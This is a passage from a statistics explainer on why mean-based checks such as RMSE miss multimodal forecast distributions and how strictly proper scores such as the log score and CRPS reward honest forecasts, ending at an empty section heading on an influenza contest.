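# Scoring forecasts with several modes: what checks on the mean miss when AI systems state their uncertainty

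## What does it mean for a forecast to have several modes?

A forecast is a claim about something nobody knows yet, such as tomorrow's temperature or the number of times a new piece of software will fail. A point forecast gives a single value. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible outcome, so it also shows how unsure the forecaster is, and in what way. Meteorologists and economists have long used predictive distributions; Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, mention the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report as an example. Many AI systems now produce them too. Grading these forecasts is awkward because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is one number. A scoring rule is a formula that takes both and returns a score.

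It helps to picture a predictive distribution as a landscape above a number line. The height of the ground over a value is the density there, and the area under any stretch of ground is the probability that the outcome falls in that stretch. The cumulative distribution is a running total of the same thing: for each value, it gives the probability that the outcome is that value or lower. It climbs steeply under a hill and hardly at all under a valley. The mean is the point where the landscape, cut out of cardboard, would balance. The variance is the average squared distance of outcomes from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in the original units. A mode is the top of a hill. A distribution with one hill is unimodal, one with two is bimodal, and "multimodal" covers two or more. (AI developers also use "multimodal" for systems that handle both text and images,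 which is an unrelated sense.)

If a forecast distribution has a single symmetric peak, its mean and mode coincide, and the mean is a reasonable summary of the forecast. But if it has two equal peaks far apart, the mean lies midway between them, where outcomes almost never fall.

### A worked example

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two normal distributions (bell curves) an outcome is drawn from. The distribution for heads is centred at −3 and the one for tails at 3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. There are three forecasts to choose from before the coin lands.

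- Forecast A is the truth: half the probability in the bell at −3 and half in the bell at 3.
- Forecast B is a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9.25.
- Forecast C is the point 0.

A and B have the same mean and the same variance, 9.25. In A, this variance is the squared distance from 0 to either centre (9) plus the variance inside each bell (0.25). But the two shapes are very different. B peaks at 0 and puts about 38 per cent of its probability between −1.5 and 1.5, while A puts about 0.1 per cent there.

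Forecast A is a mixture, a distribution produced by picking one of several component distributions at random and then drawing a value from it. Forecasts with several modes are usually written as mixtures, but not every mixture has several modes. Two equally weighted normal distributions with the same standard deviation form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In forecast A they are twelve standard deviations apart. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can draw random values from a given distribution. Its example of a multimodal task is a mixture of two exponential distributions, but this mixture has only one peak, because both components are highest at zero and fall from there.

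### Where several modes come from

The most common reason for a forecast to have several modes is probably that the outcome depends on a condition the forecaster cannot see. *A Quantile-Based Framework for Bimodal Distribution Construction* (2026) lists competing failure mechanisms, hidden subpopulations and changes of regime. In economics, *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) covers series that rise or fall sharply and then suddenly reverse. When such a series is at an extreme value, the right forecast has one mode for the run continuing and another for its collapse.

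*CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (2026) uses records of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser in Yellowstone. The eruptions tend to last either about 2 minutes or about 4.5, so someone who knows only that an eruption is coming should give a forecast with two modes. Knowing the waiting time between eruptions allows a better forecast, because short waits go with short eruptions and long waits with long ones. Both lengths are plausible only for waits between roughly 63 and 72 minutes. The number of modes in a good forecast therefore depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the geyser.

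Similarly, suppose an AI developer adds a filter to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions, and wants to forecast how many of 1,000 attacks will get through. Perhaps 900 will if the filter has a flaw that attackers can reuse, and perhaps 10 will if it doesn't. With even odds on the flaw, the mean is 455, but anyone who understood the situation would expect a count near 10 or near 900.

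Those figures are invented, but measured failures do cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment in which each model received each prompt three times. On average, 14.4 per cent of responses failed, yet 81.7 per cent of the prompt–model pairs had no failures. The remaining 18.3 per cent must therefore have failed in roughly 79 per cent of their tries. The pairs with no observed failures may include some that fail occasionally, because three tries cannot distinguish these from pairs that never fail.

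Chance differences between training runs can also produce two modes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the final layers of a small language model at random 80 times and trained each copy further on text that included some multiple-choice questions. With one blend of training text, the copies fell into two groups. One scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, the level of random guessing. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure of error. With a larger model trained on the same blend, all the copies fell into the upper group. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ten training runs at each of five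 model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned a simple repetition task, but all ten did at each of the two largest sizes. A forecast of whether the next training run will produce some skill may therefore need two modes at one model size and only one at another.

Measurement can also give a forecast several modes. Suppose an instrument records how far a needle has moved but not in which direction. A reading of 3 could mean a true position of −3 or 3, and making the instrument more precise would not settle which. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) describes many scientific problems in which several physical states would produce the same observation. The average of those states may not be a possible state. *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (2011) discusses the same problem under the heading "the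 mean considered harmful".

Finally, experts can disagree. Suppose one expert gives the bell at −3, another gives the bell at 3, and there is no reason to trust either more. Averaging their distributions produces forecast A, and averaging their best guesses produces forecast C. Disagreement of this kind appears on Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) sorts the probabilities that users gave for an event into a histogram of 100 bins and models it as a mixture. The modes there are in people's opinions about the chance of the event, not in the event itself, which either happens or does not.

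Further study could eliminate some of these modes but not others. Guilhoto and colleagues are mostly concerned with modes that would remain even with infinite data and a perfect model. The filter is different, since a thorough enough inspection might find the flaw. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, consider the objection that two modes may only reflect a variable nobody recorded, and reply that one has to work with the data at hand. That seems right for forecasting, since an honest forecast has two modes until someone inspects the filter.

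### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting and colleagues separate two qualities of a predictive distribution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often outcomes occur, so judging it requires both forecasts and outcomes. If a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20 per cent chance, about a fifth of them should happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

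Calibration and sharpness both matter, as the geyser shows. A forecaster who issues the same two-humped distribution before every eruption can be perfectly calibrated over the long run. A forecaster who uses the waiting time can also be calibrated, and gives much sharper forecasts.

Common measures of sharpness can mislead when a forecast has two modes. Forecasts A and B are equally sharp by standard deviation, and A is sharper by the width of the central interval that holds 90 per cent of the probability. But A's interval runs from −3.64 to 3.64 and mostly covers the gap between the peaks, where there is almost no probability. Two separate intervals, one around each peak, hold the same 90 per cent in less than half the total width (about 3.3 instead of 7.3). *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) reports a similar reduction on simulated data with two modes 4 units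 apart. For a target of 80 per cent coverage, methods restricted to a single interval needed average widths of 4.82 and 4.67, while methods that could split the set needed about 2.07.

### Three errors in modes

A forecast can miss a mode. If forecast A is correct, a forecast with only the bell at 3 is excellent half the time and gives no warning of the outcome the other half. One method in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* nearly did this. It put most of its probability near the current extreme value and did not clearly show collapse as a separate possibility.

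A forecast can also include a mode that the true distribution lacks. For example, the true distribution might be only the bell at 3 when the forecaster issues A. This is more likely with small samples, because random values clump by chance. *The bixplot* (Montalcini and Rousseeuw, 2025) presents a charting tool that displays separate clusters in data, with precautions against mistaking noise for clusters. By default, the tool doesn't look for two clusters in fewer than 30 values. With 30 or more, it looks for them only if a statistical test rejects a single mode at the 1 per cent level.

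The remaining error is to put every mode in the right place but give it the wrong weight. A forecaster might put 90 per cent on the bell at −3 and 10 per cent on the bell at 3 when the coin is fair. In the filter case, a developer might know exactly how bad a flaw would be but give it a 1 per cent chance when it deserves 50. Guilhoto and colleagues draw on theoretical work suggesting that diffusion and flow models, popular AI methods that turn random noise step by step into a plausible outcome, are prone to this error. These models can learn the shape of each well-separated mode and still assign it the wrong probability. As a remedy, Guilhoto and colleagues favour a mixture density network, whose outputs specify the centre, spread and weight of each component separately. Their argument concerns problems with few output variables and limited data, and it may not apply to others.

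These errors can occur together. Forecast B misses both true modes and invents one at 0.

### How an AI system gives a distribution

Many AI forecasting systems do not produce a distribution that could have two modes. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed large pre-trained models for forecasting numbers over time. Two-thirds gave only point forecasts or the parameters of a preset distribution, often one with a single mode.

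A forecaster can describe a distribution by stating quantiles, the values below which given shares of the probability lie. The median, for instance, is the 50 per cent quantile. Stating only a few quantiles can hide modes completely. The 25, 50 and 75 per cent quantiles of forecast A are −3, 0 and 3, and a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 4.45 has the same three. Montalcini and Rousseeuw likewise criticise the boxplot, a standard chart built on those quantiles, because it cannot show that data are bimodal.

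Adding more quantiles helps to reveal separate modes. The 5 and 95 per cent quantiles of A are −3.64 and 3.64, so the strips from −3.64 to −3 and from 3 to 3.64 each hold 20 per cent of the probability, while the 6 units between them hold 50 per cent. A distribution with a single peak can't be less dense in the middle than on both sides. But a list of quantiles may still miss a small mode. If a harmful outcome far above all the others has a 2 per cent chance, it lies wholly beyond the 97.5 per cent quantile, and a list that stops there will barely reflect it.

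A system can instead state a formula. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to choose a type of distribution and fill in its parameters for quantities such as the average weight of some group of American adults. The models always chose a normal, a log-normal or a Beta distribution. A normal or log-normal always has one peak, and a Beta can have two only at the opposite ends of its range. This limit probably did little harm for such averages, but it would do real harm for the filter. A histogram is more flexible. TabPFN, a tabular-data model that Landsgesell and colleagues study, gives a probability to each of many narrow bins, so it can show as many modes as its bins are fine enough to separate.

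Users can also obtain a forecast by repeated sampling, which means asking the system the same question many times and treating the answers together as the forecast. Abaskohi and colleagues queried each language model 100 times per task. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, also drew 100 samples for each series of numbers. A hundred samples will reliably reveal a large mode, but there is about a 13 per cent chance that none of them will come from a mode with 2 per cent of the probability.

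The way samples are summarised can also hide modes. Piskorz and colleagues expected that the distribution might have several modes, so they summarised it with seven quantiles instead of fitting a standard curve. *FarSky* (2026), a system for predicting sunlight over the coming hour, can draw only a limited number of samples and fits a Student-t distribution to them, a bell curve with heavier tails. If the samples fell into a cloudy group and a clear group, the fitted curve would have a single peak between them.

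Some systems can give the probabilities for a single value without sampling, because the last stage of the network, its output layer, already contains them. Chronos, a forecasting model that *SGA* (2026) describes, has a fixed vocabulary of possible values and gives each one a probability at every time step. Language models also have such an output layer, but it covers only the next fragment of text. A number often takes several fragments, which is why Piskorz and colleagues had to sample. Chronos also has to sample when it forecasts several steps ahead, and the sampled forecasts are then usually averaged into a single line. Averaging forecast A this way gives forecast C.

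## What do checks on the mean miss?

Most routine checks on numerical forecasts use a single value from each one. When the forecast is a whole distribution, that value is usually its mean, and the checks don't score the rest of the distribution. Bias is the average error. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, and R² compares the average squared error with the variance of the outcomes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that scored point forecasts, 177 used squared error.

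### What squared and absolute error reward

Suppose a forecaster believes that an outcome Y has mean m, and has to name one value, a. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

expected squared error = variance of Y + (a − m)²

The forecaster cannot affect the variance, so the best choice is a = m. Under absolute error, the best choice is the median instead. Moving a slightly upwards increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error by the same amount for every outcome above it. The move therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above a, which is true until a reaches the median.

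In the coin example, where forecast A is the truth, the mean and the median are both 0, but only about one outcome in 3.5 million falls within 0.5 of 0. A forecaster who names 3, the top of a peak, is nearly right half the time and wrong by about 6 the other half. Squaring makes the large misses dominate, so the expected squared error is 18.25 for naming 3 and 9.25 for naming 0. The expected absolute error differs little, at about 3.00 for every value between −2 and 2 and 3.20 for 3.

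The two measures favour different summaries, so it matters which one the forecaster had in mind. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, Gneiting had an informed forecaster report the true mean for each day while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The price was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean, and the informed forecaster would have scored 0.86 by reporting the median. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) likewise calls it incoherent to grade reported means by absolute error when forecasting violence.

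Squared error depends on a forecast only through its mean, so forecasts A, B and C, which all have mean 0, tie. Each has an expected squared error of 9.25, an RMSE of about 3.04, zero bias and an R² of zero. More coin tosses wouldn't separate them, because their errors are identical on every toss. Squared error is proper, since no forecast can beat the true distribution on average, but it isn't strictly proper, since other forecasts can tie with the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) compares the role of strictly proper scoring rules for whole distributions to that of squared error for the mean.

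### Why predicted means are too close together

Another defect of predicted means is that they vary less than the outcomes do, which is visible only across many predictions.

To see why, write m(x) for the average outcome among all cases in which the forecaster has the same information x. This is the conditional mean, the best possible prediction under squared error. Every outcome is m(x) plus some remainder. The remainder averages zero whatever x is, so it is uncorrelated with m(x), and the variances add:

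variance of outcomes = variance of conditional means + average variance around them

This is the law of total variance. The last term is zero only if x fully determines the outcome. Otherwise, the conditional means have a smaller variance than the outcomes.

Suppose a hundred companies install the chatbot filter, and half of the filters have the flaw. A forecaster who cannot tell which ones are flawed predicts that 455 attacks will get through at every company, although the true count at each is near 10 or near 900. The standard deviation is 445 for the outcomes and zero for the predictions. Someone who saw only the predictions would conclude that no filter lets 900 attacks through.

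More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because it brings a model's predictions closer to m(x), which itself varies too little. An overfitted model's predictions can be more spread out, but the extra spread is noise. Better information about each case helps. For example, inspecting the filters would move variance from the last term of the equation into the one before it.

*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and extends it to models trained on absolute error, which predict medians. The extension doesn't hold in general. Suppose half of the cases have a 51 per cent chance of the outcome 1, the other half have a 51 per cent chance of −1, and the outcome is otherwise 0. The medians are then 1 and −1, with a variance of 1, but the outcomes have a variance of only 0.51. So medians can exaggerate the spread as well as compress it, while means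 never exaggerate it.

### Two experiments in which the ranking reverses

Baattrup and colleagues work on inverse problems, in which a scientist infers what produced a measurement. In their synthetic task, a hidden value z is equally likely to lie anywhere between −5 and 5, and the instrument records x = z² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because x gives the approximate size of z but not its sign, the right forecast has two equal modes unless x is close to zero.

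The team trained four models on 50,000 examples and tested them on 10,000 more. The first, plain regression, was a neural network trained on squared error that gave one value per case. The second network gave the mean and standard deviation of a single normal distribution, and the third gave a mixture of two normals. The fourth was a normalizing flow, which can represent a distribution of almost any shape.

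The four measures were RMSE, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a comparison of spectra, and calibration. CRPS is a strictly proper score that adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step at the outcome. For a point forecast it equals the absolute error, so it can compare all four models. Physicists call the histogram of a quantity over all cases its spectrum. For each of the three models that gave a distribution, the team drew one random value per case and computed a chi-squared statistic for the mismatch between the histogram of these draws and the histogram of true values. Chance alone would produce a statistic of about 49. All three models did well on calibration, so it hardly separated them.

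| Method | RMSE | CRPS | Spectrum mismatch (ideal: about 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 2.877 | 2.487 | 434,000 |
| Single normal | 4.049 | 1.509 | 5,400 |
| Mixture of two normals | 4.062 | 1.286 | 61 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.091 | 1.285 | 53 |
| Flow, samples averaged | 2.879 | 2.486 | 182,000 |

Plain regression has by far the best RMSE because it predicts roughly 0 every time, which is the conditional mean for every x. Its spectrum is a spike at zero, although the true spectrum is flat. The flow and the mixture have about half the CRPS of plain regression, which is close to the best possible. Even a forecaster who knew the exact size of z would average a CRPS of 1.25, because z would still be equally likely to be positive or negative.

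The last row of the table is probably the most informative. When the team averaged 500 samples from the flow in each case, the RMSE and CRPS almost exactly matched the regression's, so the flow's mean was about as accurate as the regression's. The flow's poor RMSE seems to come from scoring one random draw per case. If the forecast is correct, the draw and the outcome vary independently around the same mean, so the expected squared error doubles and the RMSE rises by a factor of √2. That predicts an RMSE of 4.07, close to the 4.09 in the table. The flow's rank on RMSE therefore depended on whether the team scored a single draw or the average of many, and the reversal doesn't show that a good distribution has to give up accuracy in its mean.

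The mixture's success suggests that a simple model can be enough if it can express two modes. The mixture had just 645 more parameters than plain regression, which had 49,921. But when the team started training from random settings, such mixtures often collapsed into what was effectively one peak, so they placed the two centres at −1 and 1 by hand. The single normal could express uncertainty but could not represent a second peak. It still closed about four-fifths of the gap in CRPS between plain regression and the flow, even though its peak was near zero, where the truth almost never lay for most cases.

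The team also tried to repair the regression by adding a penalty for differences between the histogram of its predictions and the true histogram. The mismatch fell to 28,300, but RMSE rose to 2.958 and CRPS to 2.587. The penalty can push predictions away from zero, but x contains no information about which way to push them, so many end up on the wrong side of zero.

The other task comes from particle physics. Proton collisions can produce a top quark and its antiparticle. In the decays the team studied, two neutrinos escape undetected, so several configurations can explain the same detector record. Using about 950,000 simulated collisions, the team compared an algebraic solver, two transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) and two flows, one built from discrete steps and one running in continuous time. The main test used an angle, in radians, whose distribution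 for a single collision often has two modes.

| Method | RMSE | CRPS | Spectrum mismatch (ideal: about 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, squared error | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 |
| Transformer with histogram penalty | 1.517 | 0.950 | 11,015 |
| Algebraic solver | 1.740 | 1.036 | 462 |
| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 |
| Discrete flow, samples averaged | 1.264 | 0.870 | 31,950 |

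The pattern is the same, except that averaging the flow's samples now clearly beats the transformer, 1.264 against 1.506, instead of matching it. The transformers learned to predict the momenta of the two quarks, and the team calculated the angle from those predictions, but the angle calculated from average momenta isn't the average angle. The mean of one quantity gives the mean of another only if the relation between them is linear. In forecast A, for example, the square of the mean is 0, but the mean of the squared outcomes is 9.25. Keeping only the mean therefore loses the averages of most other quantities that depend on the outcome.

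The solver picks one configuration for each collision, so it is either close to the truth or wrong by roughly the distance between modes. Its histogram is far better than either transformer's, but it scores worse than they do on both RMSE and CRPS. For point forecasts, CRPS is just absolute error, which adds no penalty for an answer that falls between two modes.

The histogram penalty worked better on the quark pair's sideways momentum, whose distributions mostly had one peak. It cut the mismatch from 7,189 to 651, not far from the discrete flow's 489. The comparison with the angle is slightly unfair, because the final model applied the penalty only to that momentum and the pair's mass. When the team tried to apply it to the angle, the penalty stopped falling during training.

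Baattrup and colleagues state several limits. The top-quark results come from a single simulator with a simplified detector, and nobody has tested the models on real collisions. Each architecture had one training run, on a modest dataset and without exhaustive tuning, so the figures don't show the best that each could do. Four variants of the discrete flow differed very little in CRPS, which is reassuring but doesn't replace repeated runs. They also warn that a better distribution doesn't automatically produce a better physical measurement. Although the flows have by far the best spectra, their mismatches are still more than twice what chance would produce. The exact gaps may well change with more work, but the reversal is more likely to hold because it follows from what squared error rewards.

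### Why adding the variance is not enough

If the mean is too little, an obvious remedy is to grade the variance too. Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*, studied criteria that depend only on how dispersed an unknown quantity is. The score that bears their names uses a forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the outcome is y, the score is:

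2 log σ + (y − μ)²/σ²

The first term penalises forecasts that are too wide and the second those that are too narrow. This improves on RMSE, because forecast C has no spread and so gets an infinite penalty unless the outcome is exactly 0. But A and B have the same mean and variance, so they receive the same score for every outcome. Both score 3.20 if the outcome is 3, and 3.22 on average. Up to constants, the formula is the log score of a normal distribution, which is minus the logarithm of the normal density at the outcome, so applying it to A amounts to scoring B instead.

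Checking higher moments as well doesn't solve the problem. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes an error-spread score that also uses skewness, a measure of lopsidedness. A and B are both symmetric, so they tie again. A score that used the fourth power of the errors could separate this pair, but for any finite list of moments, there are different distributions that match on all of them.

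The energy score shows how little can separate a score that detects shape from one that doesn't. It compares the outcome with random draws from the forecast, X and X′, and has an adjustable exponent β:

average of |X − y|^β − ½ × average of |X − X′|^β

The first term measures how far the draws lie from the outcome, and the second gives credit for the distance between draws. The score is the CRPS when β = 1, and for any β between 0 and 2 it is strictly proper for distributions on which it is finite. At β = 2 the first term equals σ² + (y − μ)² and the second equals σ², so the spread cancels and leaves (y − μ)², the squared error of the mean. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out this limiting case. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) adds that people often evaluate probabilistic forecasts by RMSE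 anyway.

Without the second term, the score at β = 2 is σ² + (y − μ)², the average squared error of random draws from the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this quantity as the "predictive model choice criterion" and show that it isn't even proper. If A is the truth, A has an expected score of 18.5 and C has 9.25, so a forecaster who believes A gets a better, lower score by reporting the mean with no uncertainty. The single-draw RMSE figures for the flows have the same fault. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) describes a similar collapse in traffic simulation, where an error measure penalises variation in a model's parameters with nothing to offset the penalty, and so drives that variation to the edge of its permitted range.

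### When the mean is enough

Landsgesell and colleagues still consider point estimates such as the mean valid and well-understood targets, but they object to reporting one without checking whether it describes the distribution adequately. In some cases, the mean determines the whole distribution. For example, squared error is strictly proper if every candidate is a normal distribution with the same fixed variance, as *Uncertainty Estimates of Predictions via a General Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2022) notes.

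The mean can also be enough because of the decision. Suppose each successful attack on the chatbot costs 200 dollars to clean up, and the developer wants to know the expected bill. The answer is 455 × 200, or 91,000 dollars, and the two modes make no difference. The same holds for a squared cost, if it is the square of the gap between a chosen level of preparation and the outcome. The best level is then the mean. The variance affects how much the developer should expect to lose, but not what to do. (If the cost instead depended on the square of the outcome itself, and the choice changed how heavily that square counted, the variance would matter too.)

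The mean can mislead when the cost depends on a threshold. Suppose that if more than 500 of the 1,000 attacks succeed, the developer will have to withdraw the chatbot at a cost of a million dollars. Delaying the release to inspect the filter would cost 200,000 dollars and remove the risk. The mean of 455 is below the threshold, but there is a 50 per cent chance of a count near 900, so releasing without the inspection has an expected cost of 500,000 dollars and the developer should delay. If instead each attack independently had a 45.5 per cent chance of success, the mean would still be 455, but the count would exceed 500 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The expected cost of release would then be about 2,000 dollars, and the developer should release without the inspection.

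Knowing the variance as well as the mean does not always lead to the right decision. Suppose harm occurs in the coin example whenever the outcome exceeds 2. Forecast A gives this a probability of 49 per cent, B gives it 26 per cent, and C rules it out. Someone should take a precaution when the probability of harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents, which Gneiting and Raftery call the cost-loss ratio. If the precaution costs 30 and the harm costs 100, a user of A acts and pays 30, while a user of B does nothing and loses 49 on average. If the precaution costs 20, users of both forecasts act, so B leads to the same choice as A. B leads to the wrong choice only when the ratio is between 26 and 49 per cent, and a different threshold for harm would give a different range. A forecaster who doesn't know which thresholds and costs the users face cannot tell whether the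 mean and variance will be enough for them.

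## Why does a strictly proper score reward an honest distribution?

Forecasts A and B tie on any check that uses only the mean and variance, so a forecaster whose belief is A can report B without expecting a worse result. A strictly proper scoring rule removes such ties because forecasters expect a better score from reporting their own belief than from reporting any other distribution.

Write S(G, y) for the loss when the forecast is G and the outcome is y. If outcomes follow a distribution F, then S(G, F) is the average loss of forecast G. A scoring rule is proper for a class of distributions if

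S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F)

for every F and G in the class. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when G = F. The difference between them, S(G, F) − S(F, F), is the score gap, or how much worse G does on average than the true distribution. (Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, treat scores as rewards and reverse the signs.)

A scoring rule can be strictly proper for a narrow class of distributions but not for a wider one. For example, squared error is strictly proper for normal distributions with one fixed variance, but not for normal distributions whose variance can differ.

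### The log score

The log score is −ln g(y), where g is the forecast's density and y is the outcome. For discrete outcomes, g(y) is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Someone who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance expects a loss of 0.611 from reporting 70 per cent. Reporting 90 per cent raises the expected loss to 0.765, and reporting 50 per cent raises it to 0.693.

To show that honesty always wins, let f be the true density. The score gap is then the average of ln(f(y)/g(y)) over outcomes from F, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The proof that it is never negative needs only one fact about logarithms: ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = g(y)/f(y) and averaging over F gives

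average of ln(g/f) ≤ average of (g/f) − 1

The average of g/f is the total probability that G gives to outcomes that are possible under F, which cannot exceed 1. The right-hand side is therefore at most zero, and so is the left. The score gap is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only if g and f agree at essentially every possible outcome. (The argument assumes that the true distribution's own expected loss is finite.)

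The log score needs a density or discrete outcomes, so it cannot grade forecast C on a continuous scale. It also fails when outcomes are rounded to whole numbers but forecasters submit densities. A forecaster can then put a narrow spike on each whole number, and each halving of the spikes' width doubles their height and cuts the loss by 0.69, without limit. The winning forecast therefore has many modes that nobody believes in. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting challenge in 2005. Asking forecasters for the probabilities of the whole numbers fixes it.

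The log score is also local, meaning it depends only on the probability or density at the outcome that occurred. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1979 proof by Bernardo that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local score is essentially the log score.

### CRPS

The CRPS uses the cumulative distribution instead. If G(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is x or lower, then

CRPS(G, y) = ∫ (G(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

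where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 if it is above.

The proof takes one threshold x at a time. The outcome falls at or below x with true probability F(x), in which case the squared gap is (G(x) − 1)². Otherwise it is G(x)². The average of the two is

F(x)(G(x) − 1)² + (1 − F(x))G(x)² = (G(x) − F(x))² + F(x)(1 − F(x))

The last term does not depend on the forecast. Integrating over all thresholds gives a score gap of ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is zero only if the two cumulative distributions are the same. Swapping the true and forecast distributions leaves this gap unchanged, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, but can change the gap for the log score.

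CRPS is strictly proper only for distributions with a finite mean. If the mean is not finite, the integral of F(x)(1 − F(x)) is infinite, so every forecast has an infinite expected loss and the honest one does no better than the others.

The CRPS can be written in two other ways, one of which uses quantiles. Suppose a forecaster states a value q for the 90 per cent quantile and incurs a loss of 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds q, or 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising q slightly lowers the expected loss in proportion to 0.9 times the chance of an outcome above q, and raises it in proportion to 0.1 times the chance of one below. These effects balance when 90 per cent of the probability lies below q, so the honest quantile is the best answer. The same reasoning applies at any other level, and the CRPS is twice the average of these quantile losses over all levels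 from 0 to 1. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic forecasts from many teams, used this form. Each team submitted 23 quantiles, and twice the average of their losses closely approximated the CRPS.

The remaining form is the energy score with β = 1, where X and X′ are again random draws from the forecast:

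CRPS(G, y) = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

An example shows that the three agree. Suppose the forecast puts half its probability exactly on −3 and half exactly on 3, and the outcome is 3.

- **Thresholds:** between −3 and 3 the cumulative forecast is 0.5 and the step is 0, so the loss is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.
- **Quantiles:** levels above 50 per cent have a quantile of 3 and lose nothing. Levels below it have a quantile of −3 and lose 6 times the level. These average 1.5 over the lower half and 0.75 over all levels, and doubling gives 1.5.
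- **Distances:** draws are 3 from the outcome on average and 3 from each other, so the loss is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

These forms also show why the CRPS of a point forecast a equals its absolute error. The forecast's cumulative distribution jumps from 0 to 1 at a, so it differs from the step at y only between a and y, where the squared gap is 1. In the distance form, two draws from a point forecast are always identical, so the second term is zero.

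### Where the scores came from

Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score dates back at least to a 1952 paper by Good, and McCarthy clearly stated the general condition in 1956. The word "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. In 1976 Matheson and Winkler built the CRPS by adding up Brier scores over every threshold. The same construction works with other scores. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, a user guide for the scoringrules software package, uses the log score at each threshold to make a "continuous ranked logarithmic score".

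Gneiting and Raftery (2007) described all proper scores, apart from some irregular cases. For a yes-or-no event, their result can be shown on a graph of expected loss against the event's probability p. An honest forecaster reports p, and their expected loss forms a curve. A forecaster who reports a fixed probability q has an expected loss of p times the loss if the event happens plus 1 − p times the loss if it doesn't, which is a straight line in p. The score is proper if the honest curve is concave and each straight line touches it at p = q and never passes below it. For the Brier score, the honest curve is p(1 − p), and reporting q instead of p adds (p − q)² to the expected loss.

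### How improper scores invite misreporting

The linear score, which grades a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, is improper. Suppose a developer believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the chatbot filter is sound and a 40 per cent chance that it has the flaw. Reporting this scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while claiming certainty that the filter is sound scores 0.60. The developer does best by leaving out the smaller mode, which is the one that matters for safety.

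A forecaster can also gain by misreporting when the modes are equal. If the reward is the reported density at the outcome, someone who believes forecast A expects a reward of 0.28 for reporting it and almost 0.40 for reporting a very narrow spike at 3.

Rescaling can make a proper score improper. A skill score divides a forecaster's loss by the loss of a reference forecast and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the underlying score is the Brier score and the reference gives an event a 20 per cent chance. The reference loses 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so the forecaster's squared error counts sixteen times as much if it doesn't. If this is the only event scored, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50 per cent maximises their expected skill score by reporting about 6 per cent. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the advantage of misreporting becomes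 negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

### The influenza contest

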